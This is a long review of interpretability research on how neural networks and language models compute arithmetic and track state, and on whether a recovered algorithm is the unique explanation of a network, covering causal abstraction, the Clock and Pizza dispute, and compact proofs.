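"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested a formula that represents numbers as points on a helix. The experiment gave GPT-J a sum, such as 12 + 30, and replaced the activations for 12 with those the formula gives for another number, such as 45. It then measured how much this raised the model's score for 75, the answer to 45 + 30. At the best layer, the formula had 86% of the effect of the real activations for 45, compared with 74% for nine principal components and 37% for a polynomial with nine terms. The formula did less well on some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it had 66% of the full effect and the principal components had 85%, so the helix probably isn't the whole representation of a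 number.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough to complete 80% of the sums when all the others are fixed at their average values. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of these neurons with values from their formula, accuracy fell to about 75% of its level with the real inputs.

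Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but like Nanda and colleagues, they could not isolate the computation. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for which quantities GPT-J uses than for how it combines them. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. They acknowledge that the circular method may be only one of several that work together.

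In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each raise the scores of some answers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is very active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also the scores of many wrong answers. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and 158 gets the highest score because enough of these neurons raise it.

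"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" identifies the circuit that Llama3-8B uses for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On problems that the full model answers correctly, the correct answer kept 96% of its normal score when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average. On this scale, 0 is the score with the whole circuit switched off too. About 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers, or 3,200 for each operation, were enough for high accuracy. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule.

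The rules predict fairly well which problems a neuron matters for. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other problems. They also switched off, for each problem, neurons whose rules should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules.

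The two accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. If a neuron's input rises and falls with the sum, repeating every ten, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads the helix, while Nikankin and colleagues would say it implements a heuristic that responds to sums with a certain last digit. The accounts differ mainly in what comes before such neurons. In the first, the model builds one representation of the sum, which later neurons share, while in the second, many separate detectors respond to the inputs and their effects add up. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

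Researchers at Anthropic found a mixture of the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku by using attribution graphs. These are diagrams of how a model's features influence one another while it produces an answer. For 36 + 59, one path combines "near 36" and "near 60" into a total of about 92. A parallel path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description was wrong, because the graph for this longer conversation showed the same two paths. The researchers explain that the model learns to describe arithmetic from explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

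The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active outside plain sums, for instance in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A rule that applies to both sums and citations is more general than a memorised answer. But the researchers traced connections for individual examples, so their results don't show what share of the model's arithmetic works this way.

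A newer result strengthens the case for shared machinery. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this rather than add modulo 12, even though it represents the months in a circle. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that the model uses for all the tasks they tried, including ordinary sums. The neurons fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

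Goodfire's own account of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, reports that changing the output of these neurons changes the month the model gives. But the researchers had to make the signals many times larger than their natural size, and they call their story "compelling, but incomplete". An exaggerated signal can show that later layers respond to these circles, but it is weaker evidence that the circles alone determine the answer in normal use.

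All these studies point to a similar split, in which the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 carry information about the last digit, while the line and the circle with a period of 100 carry the approximate size. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so they are easy to confuse, which was also the small network's problem at k = 1. Goodfire suggests that this is why the model also represents whether a number is odd or even, since that separates 17 from both 16 and 18.

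These methods handle numbers small enough to be single tokens. For longer numbers, a model usually has to write the first digits of the answer before the last ones, so it must anticipate the carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models do this by looking just one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3, and the model must decide whether to write 3 or 4. The next column adds up to 9, which carries only if it receives a carry itself, so one digit of lookahead can't settle the matter. (The answer is 402.)

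Two random digits add up to 9 only a tenth of the time, so the shortcut usually works for two numbers. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, and the next column is ambiguous about 30% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues find that the shortcut fails on sums of several numbers and limits the models' performance. The shortcut is compact and easy to understand, but it is not a correct method of addition.

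It is also unclear how much of the mechanism for plain sums is used for other kinds of problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares heuristic neurons across symbols, word problems and code. It cites earlier work on a small set of attention connections that carry the numbers to the last position in plain sums. These connections turned out to be insufficient for word problems and code.

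### Whether a bag of rules is an algorithm

The bag of heuristics is a step-by-step procedure that checks thousands of rules, adds up their effects and chooses the answer with the highest score. The existence claim also requires the procedure to be much shorter than the network or a table of its answers. About half a million pairs of whole numbers have a sum of 1,000 or less, and Nikankin and colleagues use 3,200 neurons for addition in Llama3-8B, which is over 150 sums per neuron. A phrase like "the result is between 150 and 180" is far shorter than the thousands of weights that implement it. By these measures the bag of heuristics is fairly compact, though the phrases leave out how strongly each neuron affects each answer.

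A description of addition that uses a separate rule for each range of results is far longer than the method children learn at school, and the difference grows with the size of the numbers. With ranges 30 wide, covering results up to 1,000 takes 34 rules, and covering results up to a million takes more than 33,000. The school method stays the same length however long the numbers are. So whether a description is compact depends partly on the inputs it must cover, and anyone who says that a model adds by a short algorithm should state the range of inputs.

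A method can be exact even when some of its parts are rough. If Claude's rough path always narrowed the total to a range of ten consecutive numbers, exactly one number in the range would have the right last digit, and the two paths together would never be wrong. Whether the model has an algorithm depends on whether its parts together guarantee the right answer, as they do in the small network that adds modulo 113. The model could therefore have an algorithm even if each path is a heuristic.

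Nobody has shown such a guarantee for Llama3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, although they had expected too few to apply. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on those problems, which helps to explain the failures but would not let an auditor predict them reliably. Nikankin and colleagues also admit that they chose the types of rule themselves, so the model may be using distinctions that people wouldn't think to look for.

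These studies more strongly support the claim that the algorithm is readable than the claim that it is very short. A person can understand almost any single rule, but the complete list would be tedious to read, and 9% of the most important neurons have no label.

### Board games, orbits and shuffled objects

Researchers have also asked whether a network trained on sequences of events tracks the underlying situation. A popular test uses Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. A transcript of a game lists only the squares played. Researchers trained transformers to predict the next move from transcripts alone, then trained probes that could recover the state of the board from the activations. Many took this as evidence that the network had learned a model of the game. A later analysis, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that such a network predicts legal moves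 using many heuristics.

The two findings are compatible. A probe can show that a network represents the board, but the network might compute the state of each square with a different collection of local rules. A person could then read the board without finding any short description of how the network updates it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that probes are a poor test because a network may hold information that it doesn't use. They instead tested how a trained network generalises when it learns something new. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on a small sample. If the network generalises according to the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board by different moves. Over many rounds with new random labels, the labels it gives to different boards should also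 be unrelated on average.

Five kinds of network were trained on 20 million Othello games, and about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, and a transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84. Training on Othello improved the first score in the other four kinds of network but lowered the second in all five.

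The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. This fits poorly with the theory of optimal prediction, in which a predictor must distinguish two boards if they can lead to different moves later. The networks may be far from optimal. Or they may distinguish the boards internally, because the test measures what a network carries over to a new task rather than how it performs the old one. Fine-tuning may rely on whichever features are easiest to use, and for a network trained to predict moves, the easiest would be the list of legal moves.

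In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the mass of the sun times the mass of the planet, divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's force predictions for our solar system were poor. For a larger set of solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

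The orbit-prediction study concludes that the transformer learned piecemeal heuristics rather than a single law. The experiment shows that a network can predict almost perfectly without the concepts a physicist would use, but it is weaker evidence about whether the network's method is compact. Kepler's ellipses, for example, are a very short description that predicts orbits without the concept of force. The study did not examine the transformer's weights to see whether it used something similar.

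Testing the network on force also makes the task harder than it looks. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path depends very little on that mass, because heavy and light objects fall alike. A network that sees only positions can therefore learn almost nothing about the mass it needs to calculate the force. Testing acceleration would be fairer, because it doesn't depend on the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravity after the researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

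A more encouraging result comes from a task in which a model tracks objects through a series of rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas chose this task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) because many other problems, such as simulating a simple machine or evaluating a logical expression, reduce to rearranging five objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by difficulty. The easiest class involves only values that never change once written. The hardest class, which includes rearranging five objects, allows any interaction between a finite number of variables.

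Suppose a transformer has to track the order of five cups while someone rearranges them 100 times. If it applied one rearrangement per layer, it would need 100 layers. If it instead combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, it would need only seven. Probing can distinguish the two methods, because the number of positions at which a probe can read the correct order grows by one with each layer under the first method and doubles under the second.

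Li and colleagues compared such predictions with the results of probes and patching, and looked at attention patterns, errors and the course of training. Language models of different sizes and architectures consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles the doubling method. The other first works out whether the whole series amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders, and then uses doubling to choose among the remaining 60. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model followed the cups step by step.

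The second method combines a shortcut with a structured procedure, so a single model can use both. Models seem to find its doubling stage hard to learn robustly, and the researchers suspect that this stage relies partly on memorised cases. The researchers trained or fine-tuned all these models specifically on rearrangements. This leaves open whether ordinary language models use the same methods to follow a story or a program, although models sometimes reuse existing circuits when they learn a related task.

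### When training produces a compact procedure

The network that adds modulo 113 memorised its training pairs before it learned the rule. Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring how well the network did with only the five important frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it relied on memorisation without using these frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to rely on the circular method for the training pairs, while accuracy on the test pairs hardly changed. Over the next 4,600 passes or so, the memorised answers faded and test accuracy rose sharply.

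The main cause seems to be *weight decay*, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Both solutions answer the training pairs correctly, but the circular method does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. With less weight decay, the network took much longer to generalise, and without weight decay or other regularisation (a penalty or constraint that discourages overfitting), it never did.

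The amount of data matters for a similar reason. Memorising takes more of a network's resources with each new example, while the rule takes the same amount for any number of examples. Barez and colleagues describe a theory, due to Varma and others, in which the two solutions compete on this basis. The theory correctly predicted that a network that has learned the rule can go back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples. Others have found that the size of the initial weights can produce or prevent grokking, and that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reviews work on the critical size of the dataset and notes that grokking also happens in networks other than transformers.

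Nobody has seen one mechanism replace another so cleanly in a language model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B from the first saved version that could add well, after 23,000 training steps, to the last, after 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance throughout. Those still present in the last version provided, on average, 79% of the heuristics' contribution in the earlier versions. The researchers suggest that the model may learn simple strategies early and then reinforce them, and they don't know whether more regularisation would change this.

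Language models are trained under very different conditions from the small network. The small network learned one task with a short, exact rule from about 3,800 examples, each repeated thousands of times. In a language model's training data, sums are scattered among other text, and for most of that text a rough rule lowers the loss almost as much as an exact one. Limited capacity may still favour shared procedures, which is Goodfire's explanation for why Llama uses the same neurons for sums and months. Nobody has tested that explanation, for example by training models with different amounts of spare capacity.

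Accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of solution a network has learned. The orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly but apparently without Newton's law, while GPT-J gets a fifth of its sums wrong and still seems to use a helix. Chance also affects which solution a network learns. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the same rearrangements could learn either method, though an extra training task beforehand could push them towards one or the other.

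Tests on inputs harder than those in training are more informative about whether a model has learned a general method. Long sequences can show which of the two ways of following rearrangements a model uses, and sums of several numbers show where looking only one digit ahead fails. Success on such inputs is good evidence that a model has learned something general, but failure doesn't prove that it has no algorithm. The network that adds modulo 113 failed most of its test pairs for thousands of passes through its training data, even though the circular method was already forming in its weights.

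## Evidence on whether a recovered algorithm is the only one that fits

Nanda and colleagues' account of the network that adds modulo 113 passed every test they gave it. A different account might pass the same tests, and the uniqueness claim is true only if the evidence can rule out such alternatives. To compare accounts, researchers first need a standard for when a network implements an algorithm, and many use one called *causal abstraction*.

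### When a network implements an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the standard with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. A variable B₁ records whether the first two objects are the same.
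2. A variable B₂ records whether the last two are the same.
3. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.

To show that a network implements this algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to B₁ and B₂. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which this map is easy to see. The numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two objects. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The two neurons have equal activations only when the objects match, so the map assigns equal activations to "same".

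The map must also hold when researchers change some of the network's activations. Running the changed network and translating the result must give the same values as running the algorithm with the corresponding change. In symbols, τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, i is a change to it, H is the algorithm, τ translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

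Researchers test this with a form of patching. Suppose the *base* input is two circles followed by a square and a triangle. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. The *source* input starts with a star and a moon, which don't match. The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations for B₁ with those from the source. In the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ now both record a mismatch, so the answer becomes yes. The network passes if its answer changes to yes too. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps that the network passes:

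IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s **1**[A(b, X←s) = N(b, V←s)]

n is the number of possible inputs, b is the base input and s is the source input. A(b, X←s) is the algorithm's answer on b when its variable X is set to the value it has on s. N(b, V←s) is the network's answer on b when the activations V, which stand for X, are set to the values they have on s. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. For most networks n is far too large to test every swap, so researchers use a random sample.

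In a network trained on the task with pairs, rather than built by hand, Geiger and others found no group of neurons that corresponded to B₁ or B₂. They found both variables after rotating the activations, which means looking at weighted combinations of neurons instead of single ones. A method called *distributed alignment search* finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent. Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm can therefore depend on which maps the researcher allows.

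The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised this problem long before neural networks became common, arguing that a loose enough definition of implementing a computation makes it trivial. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and anyone can label those states afterwards as the steps of any automaton (a simple abstract computer). David Chalmers replied that the labels must also be right about what the rock would have done in other states, and that each part of the automaton's state must correspond to a separate part of the rock. Causal abstraction includes both requirements, but the triviality problem returns in a stronger form if researchers can make the map from activations to variables as complicated as they like.

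### Every reading of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation fits a network. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. The networks compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output.

They tried the two usual ways of finding an algorithm. In the first, they searched the network for a circuit that still computes XOR when the rest is removed, then assigned a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in the circuit. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and searched for neurons that act as its variables, using perfect IIA as the test. Neither method identified a single algorithm or a single location for it. The table shows the counts for two of their networks.

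| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 | 59 |
| Readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Candidate algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Candidates with a perfect IIA | 2 | 4 |
| Places where those candidates fit | 159 | 12 |

Two readings of one circuit in the second network show how the same neurons can support incompatible stories. In both, the first hidden layer works out whether the inputs are "not both 1" and whether they are "both 0". The readings differ in the second hidden layer, which has two neurons in this circuit:

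- *Algorithm 1.* The left neuron records whether the inputs are equal. The output is the opposite of the left neuron.
- *Algorithm 2.* The left neuron records whether both inputs are 1. The right neuron records whether exactly one input is 1, and the output copies the right neuron.

Both algorithms compute XOR, but they differ in what the left neuron represents and which neuron the output depends on. Both fit because the left neuron has three levels of activation, so the threshold between true and false can be set in more than one place.

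| Inputs | Left neuron's activation | Algorithm 1: "inputs are equal" | Algorithm 2: "both are 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | below 0.151 | false | false |
| 0, 0 | 0.151 to 0.397 | true | false |
| 1, 1 | above 0.397 | true | true |

One could object that the problem comes from using true-or-false labels, and that the neuron is better described as having three levels. The test that these readings passed is also fairly weak. It checks that the labels are consistent when the network runs normally, but not what happens when someone changes only one neuron. Such a change could show whether the output ignores the right neuron, as it should under Algorithm 1.

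IIA does include such changes, and only four of the 56 candidates passed it in the second network. These four are also more alike than the count suggests. One is "not both, and at least one". Another is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same neurons and differs only in whether a high activation stands for a statement or its negation. The other two compute XOR and then add a redundant step. The disagreement over where each step is computed is harder to dismiss, because each of these two algorithms fits four different assignments of its steps to neurons.

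When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one place where an algorithm fitted, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The counts for the first method are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time.

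Changes to training had mixed effects on how many explanations fitted a network. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations for each, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four operations. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower loss only slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted.

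Four possible inputs give very little evidence for choosing between algorithms, but one result from Méloux and colleagues suggests that the ambiguity may not shrink on richer tasks. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that each reproduced its answers. These circuits needn't be rival explanations, because one network can contain several circuits that each produce the same answers. Someone who describes one of them is wrong only if they say it is the only one. Papers on language models often refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues list examples.

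### Maps that can fit anything

The XOR experiments allowed only simple maps from neurons to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows the map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. It proves that, under a few conditions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task.

The proof assumes that different inputs always give different activations at every layer, that for every possible answer each layer has some setting that produces it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in its layers. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models roughly meet these conditions. Because a layer's activations determine the input, a powerful enough map can compute from them whatever any algorithm would compute. The map can also convert the algorithm's result into activations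 that make the network give that answer, since such activations exist for every answer. The map then performs the algorithm, and the network only has to pass the result on.

The researchers also trained such maps. On the task with two pairs, they searched for B₁ and B₂ in each layer of a three-layer network. With rotations, the match became much worse in the third layer, so an analyst might conclude that the network has combined the two variables by then. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this conclusion depends on the choice of map. Flexible maps even reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights.

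Further tests used language models from the Pythia family and a task called *indirect object identification*. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should predict "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models, whose weights are random. It also fitted, somewhat less well, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With a rotation, the match improved roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

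A perfect IIA can therefore mean that the map has learned the task, so a researcher who reports one should also report how the same map performs on an untrained model. Testing the map on inputs it wasn't trained on is another useful check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its IIA was low. A map that had located the model's own variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names.

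The theorem does not apply if researchers allow only rotations. But Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify that restriction formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn a little of the task.

### Random networks as a control

Untrained models are also a useful check on sparse autoencoders, because a method for finding what a model has learned should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored the features with a standard method, in which a language model writes a description of a feature from examples of text that activate it.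 The same language model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in new examples are the ones that activate the feature.

In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each word had a new random embedding every time it appeared. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of both with similar accuracy. In the smallest models, however, the trained version scored clearly better.

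A likely explanation is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders detect. For example, "serendipitous" is a rare word, and even a random network turns it into a recognisable pattern of activations. The autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a language model can easily describe it. The feature is real, but it comes from the input rather than from training.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the trained models from the random copies. Features in the random copies mostly respond to one word or a few, whereas features in the trained models respond to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They also mention earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Their result therefore shows that a good average readability score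 is not evidence that researchers have recovered something the model learned, but it doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Disputes about small trained networks show whether better evidence can settle which algorithm a network uses. The best-known dispute concerns modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks use a method it calls the Pizza, rather than the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which it calls the Clock.

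Both methods place numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers and uses its direction from the centre. On a twelve-hour dial, the halfway point between 5 and 7 lies towards 6, at 180 degrees, and doubling this angle gives a full turn, which is 12, the correct sum. The halfway point between 11 and 1 lies towards 12, at 0 degrees, and doubling that also gives 12. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza.

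The method fails for 3 and 9. They are on opposite sides of the dial, so the halfway point is the centre itself and has no direction. In general, with w as the size of one step, the two methods give a possible answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance from the centre to the point halfway between the two numbers. It is 0.87 for 5 and 7, and zero for 3 and 9, which are opposite each other. A network can still answer correctly because it uses several frequencies, and numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't opposite at another.

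The two methods can give the same answers on every pair, but the Pizza's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are and the Clock's do not. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, among others, to sort their networks. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while those whose attention weights all positions equally tended to learn the Pizza. Small changes in the settings or the starting weights could change which method a network learned, and some networks ran several imperfect methods side by side.

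Researchers could tell the Clock and the Pizza apart in a given network once they knew what to look for, which partly supports uniqueness. However, they could test for the difference only after somebody had thought of the Pizza. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have described a Pizza network wrongly, because both methods use sines and cosines.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. It compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from 0 to 34 from its remainders after division by 5 and 7. For instance, if the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 17. A prime such as 113 has no divisors to use this way, but a frequency can sort numbers into approximate classes. At k = 14, eight steps almost complete a turn, so numbers eight apart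 land close together, much as if they had the same remainder after division by 8. On this account, neurons respond to such classes, and the network combines several classes until one answer is left. The paper predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and reports experiments that agree.

If that is right, the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm at one level of detail and different algorithms at a finer one. A network then has a unique algorithm only at a chosen level of detail, and the choice depends on the purpose. The abstract account is enough to explain why the network generalises, but predicting which sums it will answer with the lowest confidence requires knowing whether it uses the Pizza algorithm.

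### Two readings of group multiplication

Another dispute concerns networks that learn to combine operations in a mathematical *group*, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cups. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same result as doing a single rearrangement from the group, and the network has to output that one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network but described neurons that detect which class a rearrangement belongs to, such as the 24 that move the first cup to the second place, and a network that combines these classes to find the answer. Both teams had evidence from the weights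 and from interventions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) addressed the conflict in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found structure in the weights that both earlier accounts had missed, and used it to give a more complete description that partly unites the two. They checked this description with a *compact proof*, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

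A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee its accuracy. Anyone can prove how accurate a network for the five cups is by running it on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, but this is the longest reasonable proof and doesn't show how the network works. A shorter proof has to cover many pairs at once. For example, it might use the weights to show that a group of neurons always favours the correct answer by some margin, and that the rest of the network is too weak to overturn this. An explanation that is wrong about the weights won't support such a proof, and a vague one will guarantee only a low accuracy. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by how much computation its proof takes and how high an accuracy the proof guarantees.

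Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They compared 102 ways of constructing a proof across 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations closer to what the network does gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, meaning the many small ways a network deviates from any tidy explanation. A proof has to hold even if these deviations all add up in the worst possible way.

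For the group of five cups, Wu and colleagues' explanation gave a proof that took about a third as much computation as the exhaustive check. The proof guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. With only the earlier explanations, they couldn't guarantee anything useful. This result is much clearer than those of the earlier experiments, although more than half of the networks still lacked a strong guarantee.

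If two explanations of a network both lead to valid compact proofs about its weights, the facts they rely on are all true of the network and can't contradict each other. But there may still be several true descriptions, and one won't necessarily give a much shorter proof than the others. The method has also needed tasks where an exhaustive check is possible or where "correct" has an exact definition, and most of what a language model does meets neither condition.

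### Restricting the maps and the algorithms

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations. This assumes that networks store variables along directions in their activations. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores one non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do, and some features of language models need several dimensions. A researcher who allows only linear maps might miss a mechanism that doesn't fit the assumption. This is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to know that a mechanism is absent.

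Geiger and colleagues don't exclude complicated maps by definition. They consider a circuit for the pairs task that computes B₁ and the final answer but never separately records whether the second pair matches. A map can still produce B₂ by checking whether B₁ agrees with the final answer. They accept that the circuit implements the three-step algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map correctly predicts the effects of the corresponding changes. But they think such an implementation may explain little, because people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training.

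They therefore want to test maps on new inputs to decide which are worth using. For example, if a child uses the three-step algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces, the same algorithm should work when the second pair is two arrows. They cite a study of language models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still be right when the prices were in Turkish lira. Testing on new inputs is more principled than relying on linearity alone, but it can only compare readings on the inputs people think to try.

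A preference for simple algorithms would also narrow the choice. Researchers need some reason to favour a simple algorithm, because real networks rarely match one perfectly and a more complicated algorithm can always copy the network's mistakes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough. They question whether researchers should reject an otherwise good explanation for having one more part than its rival, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

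### Comparing separately trained networks

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, proposes looking for what separately trained networks have in common, assuming that anything peculiar to one training run is an accident. His method finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary a lot and strongly affect the output. He calls these directions a *core* if the network can still do the task when only they are kept, and its performance falls to about chance when they are removed.

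He trained three small transformers to predict a sequence in which each of four tokens depends only on the one before it. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64 dimensions, and the cores pointed in almost completely different directions, but a linear map could convert one into another almost perfectly (correlations of about 0.99). In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, he found a single direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Reversing it made the models write the wrong form throughout a text.

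The networks' similarities may reflect the task more than the algorithm. As the work on belief states would suggest, each network has to keep track of which of the four tokens came last, and four distinct points span at most three dimensions. For verbs, Schiffman measured the models' preference as a single number, so it is less surprising that he found a single direction. In his three networks for modular addition, the cores all contained rotations, but the frequencies differed between runs, so the networks shared the general method of adding by rotation but not the exact procedure.

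Those networks also became more redundant as training with weight decay continued. Their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, because weight decay favours spreading the same computation over many frequencies. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but researchers had to remove far more dimensions to make the network fail.

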